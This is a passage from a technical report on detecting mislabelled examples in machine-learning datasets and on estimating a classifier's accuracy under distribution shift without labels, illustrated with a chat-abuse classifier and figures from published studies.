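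RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Its makers sorted the documents into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice, but never published definitions of them. Larson and Leach (2026) report in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label. They judged 10.5% of the labels wrong: 5.2% of the documents fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The mistakes were systematic. For example, almost a third of the "letters" had a wrong label, and 84% of those moved to another category were memos.

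The best published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, which a classifier can reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels. Larson and Leach retrained a range of classifiers on the corrected labels and tested them on about 1,000 documents from other sources. Accuracy, averaged over the categories, rose for every classifier, by 1.6 to 9.6 percentage points. They had to write the missing category definitions themselves, partly by looking at what each category mostly contained, and they used the same definitions to label the outside documents. Some of the gain may therefore come from the training and test labels following the same definitions.

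### Confident learning

A popular way to find wrong labels is to look for examples where a classifier confidently contradicts the label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turned this into a method that estimates both how many labels are wrong and which ones. It works with any classifier that produces probabilities:

1. Get probabilities for each example from a classifier that did not train on it. Fourfold cross-validation does this, because a classifier trained on the other three quarters predicts each quarter of the data.
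2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label. For the chat team, the thresholds might be 0.7 for abusive and 0.9 for benign.
3. Count the examples in a table of recorded labels against likely labels. An example's likely label is the class whose probability reaches the threshold. If several classes do, the most probable one wins, and if none does, the example stays out of the table.
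4. Scale up each row of the table to the full number of examples with that recorded label.

The first step matters because a large network repeats the wrong labels it trained on. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on images, 39% of which had wrong labels. By the end of training, its predictions differed from the given labels on only 0.6% of the images.

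The thresholds adjust for classifiers that are usually more confident about one class than another. Suppose an annotator marked a message as abusive and the classifier gives it a 60% probability of being benign. A rule that compared the label with the most probable class would flag this message, but confident learning would not, because the classifier usually gives benign messages a higher probability.

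Suppose the team has 1,000 labelled messages, 200 marked abusive and 800 marked benign, and the third step produces these counts:

| Recorded label | Likely abusive | Likely benign | Total in table | All with this label | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 150 | 10 | 160 | 200 | 200 × 10/160 = 12.5 |
| Benign | 16 | 640 | 656 | 800 | 800 × 16/656 = 19.5 |

The method estimates that 32 labels, or 3.2%, are wrong. The team sorts the messages by the probability of the recorded label minus the probability of the other class, and reviews the 32 lowest. The rescaling assumes that the 184 messages left out of the table are mislabelled as often as the others, which is doubtful because they are the messages on which the classifier's confidence was lowest.

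Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if three conditions hold. The chance of a wrong label must depend only on the true class, annotators must be more likely to give each label to a message of its own class than to a message of any other class, and the classifier's probabilities must fall on the right side of each threshold. The first condition fails if annotators make mistakes mostly on ambiguous messages, or if a guideline misleads them about one type of message.

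They tested the method by randomly flipping the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with rates that depended on the class, so the first condition held by design. The method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

Real labelling mistakes follow different patterns from artificial ones. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, compared several ways of ranking labels by how suspicious they are, and the results differed between the two kinds of mistake. Two simple scores did well on real mistakes: the probability of the recorded label, and the gap between it and the most probable alternative. On a version of CIFAR-10 where human annotators got 9% of the labels wrong, practically all of the 100 most suspicious labels were wrong, 11.1 times the rate in the whole dataset. Scores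 that ignored the recorded label and used only the classifier's uncertainty did worse overall.

### Checking ten public test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known datasets. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked a random sample. The workers saw the recorded label and the classifier's suggestion without being told which was which, and chose one, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five supported the recorded label, the researchers counted it as wrong.

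| Dataset | Flagged examples checked | Judged wrong | Share of flags confirmed | Wrong labels in the dataset, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
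| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate was at least 3.3%, but many of the labels counted as errors were not plain mistakes. Of the 2,916 on ImageNet, the workers agreed on a replacement for 1,428. They thought that both the original label and the proposed replacement applied to 597 images and that neither applied to 293, and they reached no majority on the other 598.

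Removing the wrong labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers largely unchanged, but the order changed drastically on the 1,428 images with a replacement label. NASNet, a large network, came first on the recorded labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first, with 82% correct against NASNet's 66%. These images make up 2.9% of the test set. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if such images made up about 9% of the test set.

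They suggested that large networks learn the annotators' systematic mistakes from the training split and score higher by repeating them on the test split. Random label errors could not reverse a ranking in this way. However, the researchers used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious images, which may have favoured similar networks, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 ranked first and second on the corrected labels. A similar reversal on CIFAR-10 involved only 18 images.

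### Wrong labels and hard examples

Confident learning can flag a correct label when the example is hard or unusual, because the classifier confidently predicts a different class. The false alarms in the ten datasets included a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, labelled "airplane". On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where few labels are wrong, at least four in five flags were false alarms.

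Confident learning had better precision in Li and colleagues' tests on 11 image datasets with many wrong labels, where 85% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It also flagged 4.6% of the original CIFAR-100 labels, which Li and colleagues treated as correct. Some of those flags may have been right, since at least 5.85% of the labels in the CIFAR-100 test split are wrong.

Confident learning also misses many wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine 934 flagged ImageNet images and 1,000 unflagged ones, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the Mechanical Turk workers' five. The experts judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones wrong. Since only 11% of the images were flagged, this puts the true share of wrong labels nearer 20% than 6%, and means the method found only about a quarter of them. These figures depend heavily on what counts as an error.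 More than half of the wrong labels among the unflagged images were on pictures that showed two of the classes, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clear replacement label.

Confident learning did no better on RVL-CDIP. It estimated that 2% to 6% of the test labels were wrong, and it identified fewer than a quarter of the 11.8% that the full review found. Larson and Leach explain that a classifier trained on consistent mistakes learns to repeat them confidently. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also found that confident learning gains precision but finds far fewer of the wrong labels.

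Li and colleagues designed a method for classifiers that have memorised their wrong labels. For each training example, it calculates how the network's parameters would have to change to fit the label better, and compares the pattern of changes with the typical pattern for each class. It flags the example if switching to the nearest other class makes the pattern fit better. Of the labels it flagged, 94% were wrong. But on a version of CIFAR-100 with human mistakes, it found 54% of the mix-ups between unrelated classes and only 28% of those between classes in the same group, which people easily confuse.

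Deleting flagged examples without checking them would make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose the chat classifier's confident predictions differ from the labels on 32 of the 1,000 test messages, and 16 of those labels are wrong. Correcting the 16 labels raises its accuracy from 92% to 93.6%. Deleting all 32 messages raises it to 95%, because that also removes 16 of the classifier's real mistakes.

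MIT's 2023 lecture slides, *Data-centric Evaluation of ML Models*, list five reasons a prediction may differ from the label, each with its own remedy. The chat examples here are illustrations.

| Reason | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | An annotator marked a threat as harmless | Correct the label |
| No class fits | A string of random characters | Remove it, or add a class for such inputs |
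| The example is unlike the others | A threat in a dialect absent from the training split | Collect more like it, unless users will never send any |
| The type of classifier is unsuitable | Sarcasm, for a classifier that only counts words | Try another type |
| Nearly identical inputs have different labels | The same joke, marked abusive once and harmless once | Define the classes more clearly |

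Even with clear classes, two careful annotators can disagree without either being wrong. *EVADE*, by Zuo, Plank and Peng, discusses this problem in tasks where the annotator judges whether one sentence follows from another and several answers can be valid for the same pair.

### Language models as label checkers

A language model can check labels without training on the dataset, which makes it less likely to have learned the annotators' mistakes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues tested this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), using four datasets whose labels record whether a text is consistent with its source. They had four language models, each with four prompts, label 160 examples from each dataset, and averaged the models' probabilities. Two of them then judged every example where the average contradicted the recorded label, without seeing either answer.

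They found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. Wrong labels caused slightly under half of the contradictions, and over two-thirds of those where the models' confidence was above 95%.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth. DeBERTa-v3 had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. The procedure also favoured the language models, because the researchers reviewed only labels that conflicted with those models' answers. A correction could turn an apparent mistake into a right answer, but a wrong label that matched the models' answers went uncorrected.

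*Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, reports a similar selection for its benchmarks. The developers had three frontier models review every question that at least one strong model had answered wrongly. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions (5.3%), about half of them because the recorded answer was wrong. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks. They acknowledge that this method cannot find faulty questions that every model appears to answer correctly.

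A label is often right even when many models agree on a different answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the recorded one. GPT-5.4 checked about 1,000 of these against authoritative sources and found the recorded answer wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. The 23.8% is the precision of the flags. The benchmarks' overall error rate could be much lower, because the audit checked only flagged questions.

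To find out what a checker misses, people have to read some of the items it passes. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long-running conversations, used a second language model to review all 1,533 items. The model raised a significant question about 443 of them. People read samples of these and confirmed a defect in between half and three-quarters, depending on the group. They found no wrong answers among 119 unflagged items, which suggests that fewer than about 2.5% of the items the model passed have wrong answers. *RealCompanion* had to run the review twice because its first instructions to the model described some of the correct answers wrongly.

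Other results are more mixed:

- Stanford AI Lab combined statistics on how models answer each question with a first review by a language model. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the top-ranked questions turned out to be flawed.
- *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks for AI agents, one of software repairs and one of command-line tasks. It found 35% to 60% of the defects when it also had to identify the right cause. Counting every flag as a success would have overstated detection by up to 54 points.
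- *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the examples it examined from two datasets that translate English into formal logic. Language models scored 11 to 23 points higher on the corrected versions. The researchers also used a language model to direct human reviewers to the examples most likely to be wrong.

### Using the unlabelled pool to check the labels

The methods so far examine only labelled messages. The team can also compare the class frequencies recorded in the splits with those the classifier predicts on the unlabelled pool. If the splits and the pool are random samples of the same traffic, the frequencies should match once the team corrects the predicted ones for the classifier's catch rate and false alarm rate. A mismatch could mean that one batch of annotators was too strict or too lenient, or that the traffic has changed. The chat team would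 first have to allow for the extra abusive messages in its test split.

A faulty guideline can pass this check. Suppose 5% of the traffic is abusive, but a fifth of that abuse counts as joking under the guideline. The labelled rate is then 4%, and a classifier that has learned the guideline also predicts about 4% on the pool.

To find such an error, the team needs new annotators who work from the platform's rules and have not seen the old guideline. They should label a random sample of the pool without seeing the classifier's predictions. A few hundred messages are enough to estimate how often they disagree with the classifier. The team can mix in a random sample of old test messages with their labels hidden. If the new labels for these messages often differ from the old ones, the guideline is a likely cause. If they mostly match, but the annotators often disagree with the classifier on the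 pool, the traffic has probably changed.

A random sample can give an error rate close to that of a full review. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues checked 16,000 RVL-CDIP training documents, 1,000 from each category, and judged 9.8% of the labels wrong. The review of all 320,000 training documents found 10.5% of the labels wrong.

The new annotators will not always agree. The two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues agreed on only 76% of the disputed examples at first, and on 93% after discussing them. If the chat team's new annotators still disagree about joking insults after discussing them, the platform's rules are probably unclear, and the team has to decide what the rules mean before it can count any of those labels as wrong.

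## Predicting accuracy from confidence and agreement, 2021–2026

Correcting wrong labels makes a held-out score more reliable, but the score still describes the source population. Since 2021, researchers have published methods that predict a neural network's accuracy on an unlabelled pool from its confidence on the pool, its disagreement with other networks, or both. Older methods, such as the three-classifier solution, derive accuracy from an explicit assumption about the classifiers' mistakes. Most of the newer ones rely on patterns that researchers noticed in experiments, so the main evidence for them is how close their predictions came to the true accuracy on labelled benchmarks.

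### Average confidence

The simplest prediction is the classifier's average confidence on the pool. If the classifier is well calibrated there, its average confidence equals its accuracy.

On the chat team's test split, 80% of the flagged messages and 5% of the others were abusive. If the classifier gives every flagged message a 0.8 probability of abuse and every other message 0.05, it is perfectly calibrated on that split. Its average confidence there is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 92%, the same as its accuracy. On the pool, where it flags 5.75% of messages, its average confidence is 94.1%.

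The same probabilities also give estimates of precision and catch rate. The 575 flagged messages should include 575 × 0.8 = 460 abusive ones, and the other 9,425 should include 9,425 × 0.05, or about 471. The estimated precision is therefore 80%, and the estimated catch rate is 460/931, or 49%. The table compares these estimates with the two explanations of the flag rate from the start of the report.

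| | Estimate from the probabilities | 1% of the pool is abusive, classifier works as before | 20% is abusive, with coded spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 94.9% | 77.8% |
| Precision | 80% | 14% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 49% | 80% | 9% |

If 1% of the pool is abusive, the accuracy estimate is less than a point off, but only because the classifier's overconfidence about the messages it flags nearly cancels its underconfidence about the rest. These errors don't cancel in the estimates of precision and catch rate, so those can be wrong even when the accuracy estimate is good. The correction for label shift by Saerens and colleagues would fix all three estimates in this case by lowering the probability for flagged messages from 0.8 to 0.14. It would make the same change if the abusers were using coded spellings, and the estimates would then be wrong.

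Neural networks are also often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, found that average confidence differed from true accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on natural shifts of ImageNet and by 33.5 points on satellite photographs. Developers can reduce overconfidence without changing the predicted classes by using temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on the validation split. Temperature scaling cut the two errors to 6.0 and 12.8 points. It cannot remove them entirely, because the number that suits the source population may not suit the target population.

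Another estimator, difference of confidences, subtracts the drop in average confidence from the validation accuracy. If a classifier has a validation accuracy of 92%, and its average confidence falls from 96% on the validation split to 90% on the pool, the method predicts an accuracy of 86%. This allows for constant overconfidence, here four points, but assumes that accuracy falls by one point for every point of confidence. After temperature scaling, the method was hardly better than average confidence on most of the datasets Garg and colleagues tried.

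### Counting the inputs below a threshold

Garg and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't treat confidence as a probability at all. Average Thresholded Confidence, or ATC, works as follows:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the validation split, say 92%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 8% of the validation examples fall below.
3. Count the share of the pool that falls below the same threshold. If it is 17%, predict an accuracy of 83%.

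ATC can estimate the accuracy on a pool without identifying the mistakes. It needs only the number of examples below the threshold to match the number of errors, so a wrong prediction above the threshold can be offset by a correct one below it.

A threshold chosen on one population can work on another if the share of messages below it matches the error rate within each type of message. On the test split, the chat classifier was wrong on 20% of short messages and 5% of long ones. Suppose the same percentages of short and long messages fall below the threshold. If 80% of the pool is short, the pool's error rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%, and 17% of the pool falls below the threshold. ATC then estimates the error rate correctly for any mix of short and long messages.

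Garg and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified classifier that relies partly on a misleading feature, such as a hashtag that abusers happen to favour. Such a feature is correlated with the label in the source population but does not determine it. ATC's estimate stays accurate however much this correlation weakens, but it can be too high if the range of the reliable feature also narrows. ATC would also overestimate accuracy on coded spellings that the classifier confidently treats as harmless, because few of those messages would fall below the threshold.

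The researchers also tried a version of ATC that replaces confidence with negative entropy, which depends on all the class probabilities and is highest when one class has almost all of the probability. This version usually did best. For a two-class classifier such as the chat team's, both versions give the same estimate, because both scores put the messages in the same order. Temperature scaling does not change ATC's estimate with two classes either.

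Their tests covered photographs, satellite and microscope images, handwritten digits, product reviews and online comments. The shifts included blur and other artificial corruptions, newly collected test images, and kinds of object absent from the training data. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. Seed disagreement is the share of inputs for which two separately trained networks predict different classes.

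| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Seed disagreement | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite photographs | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
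| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate of the four in every row, but its errors varied widely. It was off by 7.1 points on the online comments, which are the closest match to the chat team's problem. Living-17 groups ImageNet's animal classes into 17 broad ones, so a test can include subtypes the network never saw in training, such as new breeds within a class of dogs. On four datasets of this kind, ATC's average error on new subtypes ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

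A team with labels from some shifted datasets can fit a line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. Garg and colleagues fitted such a line to the familiar subtypes of Living-17 and applied it to the new ones. The line cut the error of difference of confidences from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC, which needs no such line, had an error of 10.2. A line learned from one kind of shift therefore predicts poorly under another. Garg and colleagues also proved that no estimator can work for every kind of shift. The next section covers this result.

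### Disagreement between training runs

Co-validation derives only a lower bound on the error from the disagreement between two classifiers. In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal reported that two neural networks trained on separate datasets disagreed about as often as each was wrong, and that the same held for some other classifiers. The triangle inequality alone would allow any disagreement rate from zero to twice the error rate.

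Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement between two networks can estimate their test error even when both train on the same data. The networks need only different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, networks that shared training data but had different starting parameters were wrong on 33.7% of test images and disagreed on 30.7%. Networks trained on separate data were wrong on 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%. In plots of many networks with the same training data, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so the estimate tended to be too low.

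The disagreement also tracked small differences in error between networks of different widths and depths, or with different training settings. The correlation was weaker when all the networks used data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or none did, with an R² of about 0.7, compared with more than 0.85 for most of the full sets of networks.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two training runs disagree equals the error rate of a single run, on average, if the runs are well calibrated as a group. Here the confidence in a class is the share of runs that predict it. If 90% of runs classify each of 100 messages as abusive, calibration requires that 90 of those messages really are abusive. Two runs picked at random disagree on a message with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. A single run is wrong on average on 10% of the 90 abusive messages and 90% of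 the ten harmless ones, or 9 + 9 = 18 messages in 100. The two rates match at every level of confidence, so they match overall.

For a disagreement of 18%, co-validation gives only a minimum error of 10%. If the runs are calibrated as a group, the error is 18%. The error is 10% when the runs spread their mistakes evenly over the messages, but they are then underconfident as a group, since the majority is always right. Runs that all make the same mistakes are overconfident as a group. Calibration rules out both cases.

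The theorem is about averages over many training runs, but in the experiments a single pair of runs was enough. This is surprising because a group of only two runs is badly calibrated. Jiang and Baek, two of the researchers, say in a 2022 blog post on the work, *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, that disagreement varies very little from one pair to the next and that nobody has fully explained why.

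Evidence on shifted data was mixed from the start. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image and tested them on others, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

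Kirsch and Gal (2022) repeated the work independently in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. On both datasets, calibration worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theorem is therefore least reliable on the data where a warning is most needed. Checking calibration on the pool would also require labels, which a team could use to measure accuracy directly. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, though calibration could not fully explain this.

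Seed disagreement did much worse on the two text datasets in Garg and colleagues' tests, missing the true accuracy by 17.9 points on reviews and 16.7 on comments. Both networks in each pair started from the same pretrained language model, which may have led them to share mistakes despite their different seeds. If the chat team builds its classifiers this way, the method may be unreliable for them too.

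### Agreement on the line

Seed disagreement is an estimate for one type of network at a time. Baek and colleagues found a way to use many networks of different types together. Fitting the accuracy line from the section on fresh test sets requires labels from the target population, but agreement rates require none and, for neural networks, often follow nearly the same line. This suggests a procedure:

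1. Collect several networks and measure how often each pair agrees, on held-out source data and on the pool.
2. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a straight line to them.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the prediction is unreliable.
4. Convert a network's accuracy on the held-out data to the probit scale, apply the line, and convert the result back.

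For ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 75% accuracy on the original data has a probit score of 0.674. Its predicted score on ImageNetV2 is 0.972 × 0.674 − 0.274 = 0.38, which is an accuracy of about 65%. The line through the true accuracies has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and gives about 63%. The agreement line therefore predicts a drop of ten points without any new labels, compared with twelve points for the line through the true accuracies.

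A refined version also uses how often a particular network agrees with the others on the pool. Suppose the slope is 0.9, and two networks each have 92% accuracy on the held-out data, where they agree on 94% of inputs. On the pool they agree on 88%. The method predicts their average probit score on the pool by starting from the score for 88% agreement and adding the slope times the gap between accuracy and agreement on the held-out data:

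1.175 + 0.9 × (1.405 − 1.555) = 1.04

This corresponds to an accuracy of about 85%. Each pair of networks gives one such equation, so with three or more networks the team can solve for each one's accuracy. Platanios and colleagues also solve for accuracy with three classifiers, but they assume that the classifiers' errors are independent, while this method assumes that accuracy and agreement fall on the same line.

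Baek and colleagues compared the refined version with other estimators on benchmarks that each had at least 50 networks. The table gives average errors in percentage points. Plain disagreement uses the disagreement rate itself as the estimate of error.

| Shifted dataset | R² of the agreement line | Agreement on the line | ATC | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
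| CIFAR-10.2 (new images) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (new images) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite photographs | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

They report that the method's error is at most two percentage points where the line holds. This is true of six of the eight such shifts they tested, and ImageNetV2 is only slightly over. The clear exception is CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line fits almost perfectly but has a slope of 0.839, compared with 0.768 for the accuracy line. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original images, the agreement line predicts 88% and the accuracy line 84%. A good fit in the third step therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction, but a poor fit is still a useful warning.

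The check gave that warning on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line. The method's errors there were about five points, smaller than ATC's, but average confidence did slightly better on iWildCam, with an error of 4.5 points. ATC's predictions were particularly poor for networks with low accuracy on the shifted data, while predictions from the line were about equally good for strong and weak networks.

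The accuracy and agreement lines match only for neural networks. Random forests, support vector machines and several other classifiers follow the same accuracy line as the networks on foggy CIFAR-10 images, but their agreement rates follow a different line. A chat team with a simple word-counting classifier could not use the method.

A team with one neural network can use this method without training dozens more. Baek and colleagues saved one network at regular points during training and treated the saved versions as separate networks. The line fitted to these versions predicted accuracy throughout training to within an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The researchers also found a similar pattern for F1 scores on a reading-comprehension task.

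### An upper limit on the error

A team deciding whether to keep a classifier running may care more about how high its error could be than about the best estimate of that error. Estimators that are right on average can greatly underestimate the error on a particular pool. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) therefore looked for an upper limit on the error.

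Their method, Dis², starts from a quantity they call the disagreement discrepancy. For two classifiers, it is the rate at which they disagree on the target population minus the rate at which they disagree on the source population. If one of the two were a perfect classifier, the discrepancy would be exactly the rise in the other's error. The true labels of the pool are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to make the discrepancy as large as it can. The critic agrees with the original classifier on source data as much as possible and contradicts it on the pool as much as possible. They then assume that the truth is no worse than the critic:

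target error ≤ source error + discrepancy with the critic

Suppose the chat classifier has an error of 8% on the test split, and the critic contradicts it on 2% of the test split and 20% of the pool. The discrepancy is 18 points, so the error on the pool should be at most 26%. The full bound adds a term for sampling error, which depends on the number of labelled source examples n, the number of pool inputs m, and the accepted risk δ that chance breaks the bound:

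√((n + 4m) × ln(1/δ)/(2nm))

For 1,000 test messages, 10,000 pool messages and a risk of 1%, this adds 9.7 points and raises the limit to 35.7%. A pool of a million messages would hardly help, because the added term depends mostly on the size of the test split. With 10,000 messages in both the test split and the pool, the term would fall to 3.4 points.

The limit is useful only if the choice of critics is restricted, because a critic free to learn anything could agree with the classifier on all the source data and contradict it on the whole pool. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which can only draw flat boundaries through the features that the network has already learned, or through its raw class scores. They argue that the true labels usually follow a fairly simple rule in terms of those features, so the most unfavourable linear critic should make the classifier look at least as bad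 as the true labels do. Older bounds measured how easily a classifier could tell the source from the target, and gave no information whenever the two were easy to separate. With linear critics, a harmless difference between the populations does not automatically produce a high limit, because a critic also has to fit the source labels.

The approach resembles Detectron, which only raises an alarm, and both can miss errors when the network's features for coded abuse are the same as for harmless messages. The true error may then exceed the limit.

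Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true error in percentage points, and the share of predictions for which the true error was no higher than predicted. Both versions of Dis² use the raw class scores.

| Method | Average distance | True error no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
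| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Dis² with the sampling term | 15.0 | 99% |
| Dis² without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

An unbiased estimator would underestimate the error about half the time. ATC underestimated it for 70% of shifts, by an average of 8.4 points in those cases. The upper limit on error from Dis² almost always held, but it was 15 points away from the true error on average.

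These figures exclude networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which train a network to learn features that look the same in the source data and the pool. This leaves the critic few differences to use, and the limit held for only 75% of shifts with these networks. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this failure from their assumption, which is an advantage over estimators whose conditions are unknown. A version that gives the critic all of the network's features held for every shift, even with these networks, but was 19 points from the true error on average.

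### Testing for a drop beyond a set margin

*Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a statistical test to decide whether to keep using a classifier. It estimates the probability that the classifier is right about each input in the test split and the pool, by combining several signals that help predict correctness. It then tests whether the average probability on the pool is lower than the average on the test split by more than a margin the user chooses.

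The test is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The classifier passes only if the data rule out a drop in accuracy larger than the margin. In an ordinary test, the classifier fails only if there is evidence that accuracy has fallen, so it can pass because the pool is too small to show a drop.

Suppose the chat team accepts a drop of up to three points, and the estimated accuracy is one point lower on the pool than on the test split. If that estimated drop could be off by 1.5 points, the true drop is at most 2.5 points and the classifier passes. With a smaller pool, the same estimate might be off by four points, so the drop could be as large as five points and the classifier would fail.

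This controls the risk from small samples, but the test can only be as good as the estimated probabilities. If those probabilities stay high on coded abuse, a larger pool increases the statistical confidence in a wrong result.

### How predictions spread across the classes

A confident network may still be inaccurate if it assigns too many inputs to a few classes, for example by labelling every shifted image a bird. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores that measure a network's confidence, the spread of its predictions across the classes (dispersity), or both.

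The nuclear norm performed best overall. It treats the predictions as a table with one row per input and one column per class, and adds up the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in different directions. Deng and colleagues scale the sum so it cannot exceed 1. With ten classes, a network that is certain about every input and predicts each class equally often scores 1. If it is certain that every input belongs to the same class, it scores 0.32, although its average confidence is also 100%. If it gives every class a probability of 10% for every input, it scores 0.1.

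Deng and colleagues took 16 combinations of a network and a set of shifted image datasets, and measured how closely each score followed true accuracy from one dataset to the next. The average R² was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for ATC and 0.86 for average confidence. These figures do not show how many points a predicted accuracy would be off. To turn a score into an accuracy, a team has to fit a line to datasets with known labels. Deng and colleagues fitted it to artificially corrupted copies of labelled images, which are easy to make, and several real shifted datasets lay close to the line. Garg and colleagues' results with new subtypes are a reason for caution about using such a line for every kind of shift.

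Deng and colleagues also used the scores to rank many networks on a single unlabelled dataset. The nuclear norm had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with true accuracy, compared with 0.76 for ATC. ATC's correlation was 0.99 on ImageNetV2 but only 0.11 on Camelyon17, where the nuclear norm's was 0.77.

Spread is a good sign only if the true classes are also well spread. For the chat team's two classes, a perfect classifier would have a nuclear norm of 0.95 if 20% of messages were abusive, but 0.77 if only 1% were. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 0.71. Deng and colleagues removed images to make some classes rarer than others. The combined scores became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common, while average confidence and difference of confidences kept working. With 1% abuse, the chat team's ratio is about 0.01, well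 below that threshold.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, compared several of these estimators on radar recordings of ships and buoys off the Chinese coast, made over three days as the roughness of the sea varied. They trained eight detectors, each on one of 71 recordings, and estimated each detector's error on the other 70. Because most of the errors were small, they grouped the results by true error and gave each group equal weight.

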